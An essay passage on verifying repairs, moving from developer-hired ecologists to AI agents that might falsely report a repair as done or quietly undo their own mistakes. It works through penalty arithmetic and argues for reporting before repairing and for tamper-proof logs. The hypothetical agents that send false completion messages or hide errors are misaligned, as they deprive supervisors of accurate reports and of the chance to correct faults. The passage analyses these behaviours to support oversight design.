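Developers in England hire the ecologists who assess their sites, and may implicitly pressure them to report a smaller obligation. Choosing a more generous category for a piece of grassland can halve the habitat the developer must provide. When zu Ermgassen gave seven grassland specialists the survey information from actual applications, they agreed with both the recorded habitat type and its condition only 31% of the time. The sample was too small to support firm conclusions, and honest disagreement could explain the low agreement. A regulator could avoid the conflict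 of interest by charging developers a fee and choosing the assessor itself.

Independent assessors can still be inaccurate. Van der Lee and colleagues cite research in which the number of credits for a site varied by about 34% depending on who assessed it and how. Clear criteria and a second opinion would help, but both cost money.

An agent shouldn't certify its own repairs either. If a message reading "alarm restored" ends the charge, training may produce an agent that sends the message without restoring the alarm. Suppose the real repair takes 2 points of effort and an inspector checks one message in ten. A false message saves 2 points, so the penalty for being caught must exceed 20 points to make lying worse on average than doing the repair. If the inspector checked half the messages, the penalty would only have to exceed 4 points.

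If the agent only has to restore something, a simple program can often check the repair, for instance by comparing a file with a saved copy. A program can't as easily judge whether a new vase is as good as the old one. A second copy of the same AI model might make the same mistakes as the first, so a person should judge the replacement when it matters.

### What a quiet repair hides

Lindner and colleagues say that an agent that undoes the results of its earlier actions "covers up its tracks". They use the phrase for both helpful and harmful repairs, and don't discuss how such repairs affect the people supervising the agent. But even a perfect repair can deprive supervisors of information they need.

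Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in one job out of 50 and restores it 49 times out of 50. Over 2,500 jobs, it makes 50 mistakes, but its supervisor sees only one missing file. The supervisor may conclude that the agent is reliable and give it work on a system without backups, where it would lose one file every 50 jobs. If the agent had reported each mistake, someone could have looked for the cause after the first few.

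A repair can also destroy evidence. Restoring a corrupted database from a backup overwrites the corrupted version, which an engineer may need in order to find the fault. The agent should save a copy of the damaged state before it repairs anything.

Penalizing mistakes can encourage the agent to hide them. Suppose the agent loses 3 points if anyone learns of a mistake, and a supervisor notices 30% of unreported mistakes. The agent then loses 3 points if it reports a mistake and an average of 0.9 if it stays silent. An extra penalty of more than 7 points for unreported mistakes that the supervisor discovers would make reporting the better choice, since 0.3 × (3 + 7) = 3. Rewarding the agent for each report would be riskier, because it could then make mistakes just to report them.

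### Report, then repair

The agent should normally stop, save the damaged state, report what happened and what it proposes to do, and wait for an answer before repairing anything. The supervisor may know that a colleague has been working from a file the agent changed, or that nobody needs the old version. Reporting first also means that people already know what happened if the repair goes wrong or somebody switches the agent off halfway through.

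Requiring approval for every repair would waste people's attention. If an agent overwrites its own draft and can restore it exactly, logging the repair is enough, as long as the agent can't edit the log. The supervisor can then review the entries together and notice if the same mistake keeps happening.

In an emergency, waiting may do more harm than a hasty repair. Suppose an agent has started emailing customers the wrong price, at 100 emails a minute, and its supervisor takes 20 minutes to reply. Waiting would send 2,000 more wrong emails, whereas pausing the mailing would at most delay it briefly, so the agent should pause it immediately. It should still wait for the supervisor before emailing a correction to customers who already received the wrong price, because the correction can't be unsent and the supervisor may want to honour the price.

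An agent that has published a list of salaries should take the page down at once, but keep a copy of it and the record of who opened it. If it has started a fire, it should sound the alarm and use the extinguisher. In each case the agent can send its report while it acts, so it should almost always report, even when the emergency justifies acting without waiting for permission.

The designer should list in advance which actions the agent may take without permission, because an agent that decided for itself what counted as an emergency could treat every mistake as one. The designer should favour actions that stop the harm and are easy to reverse, such as pausing a mailing.
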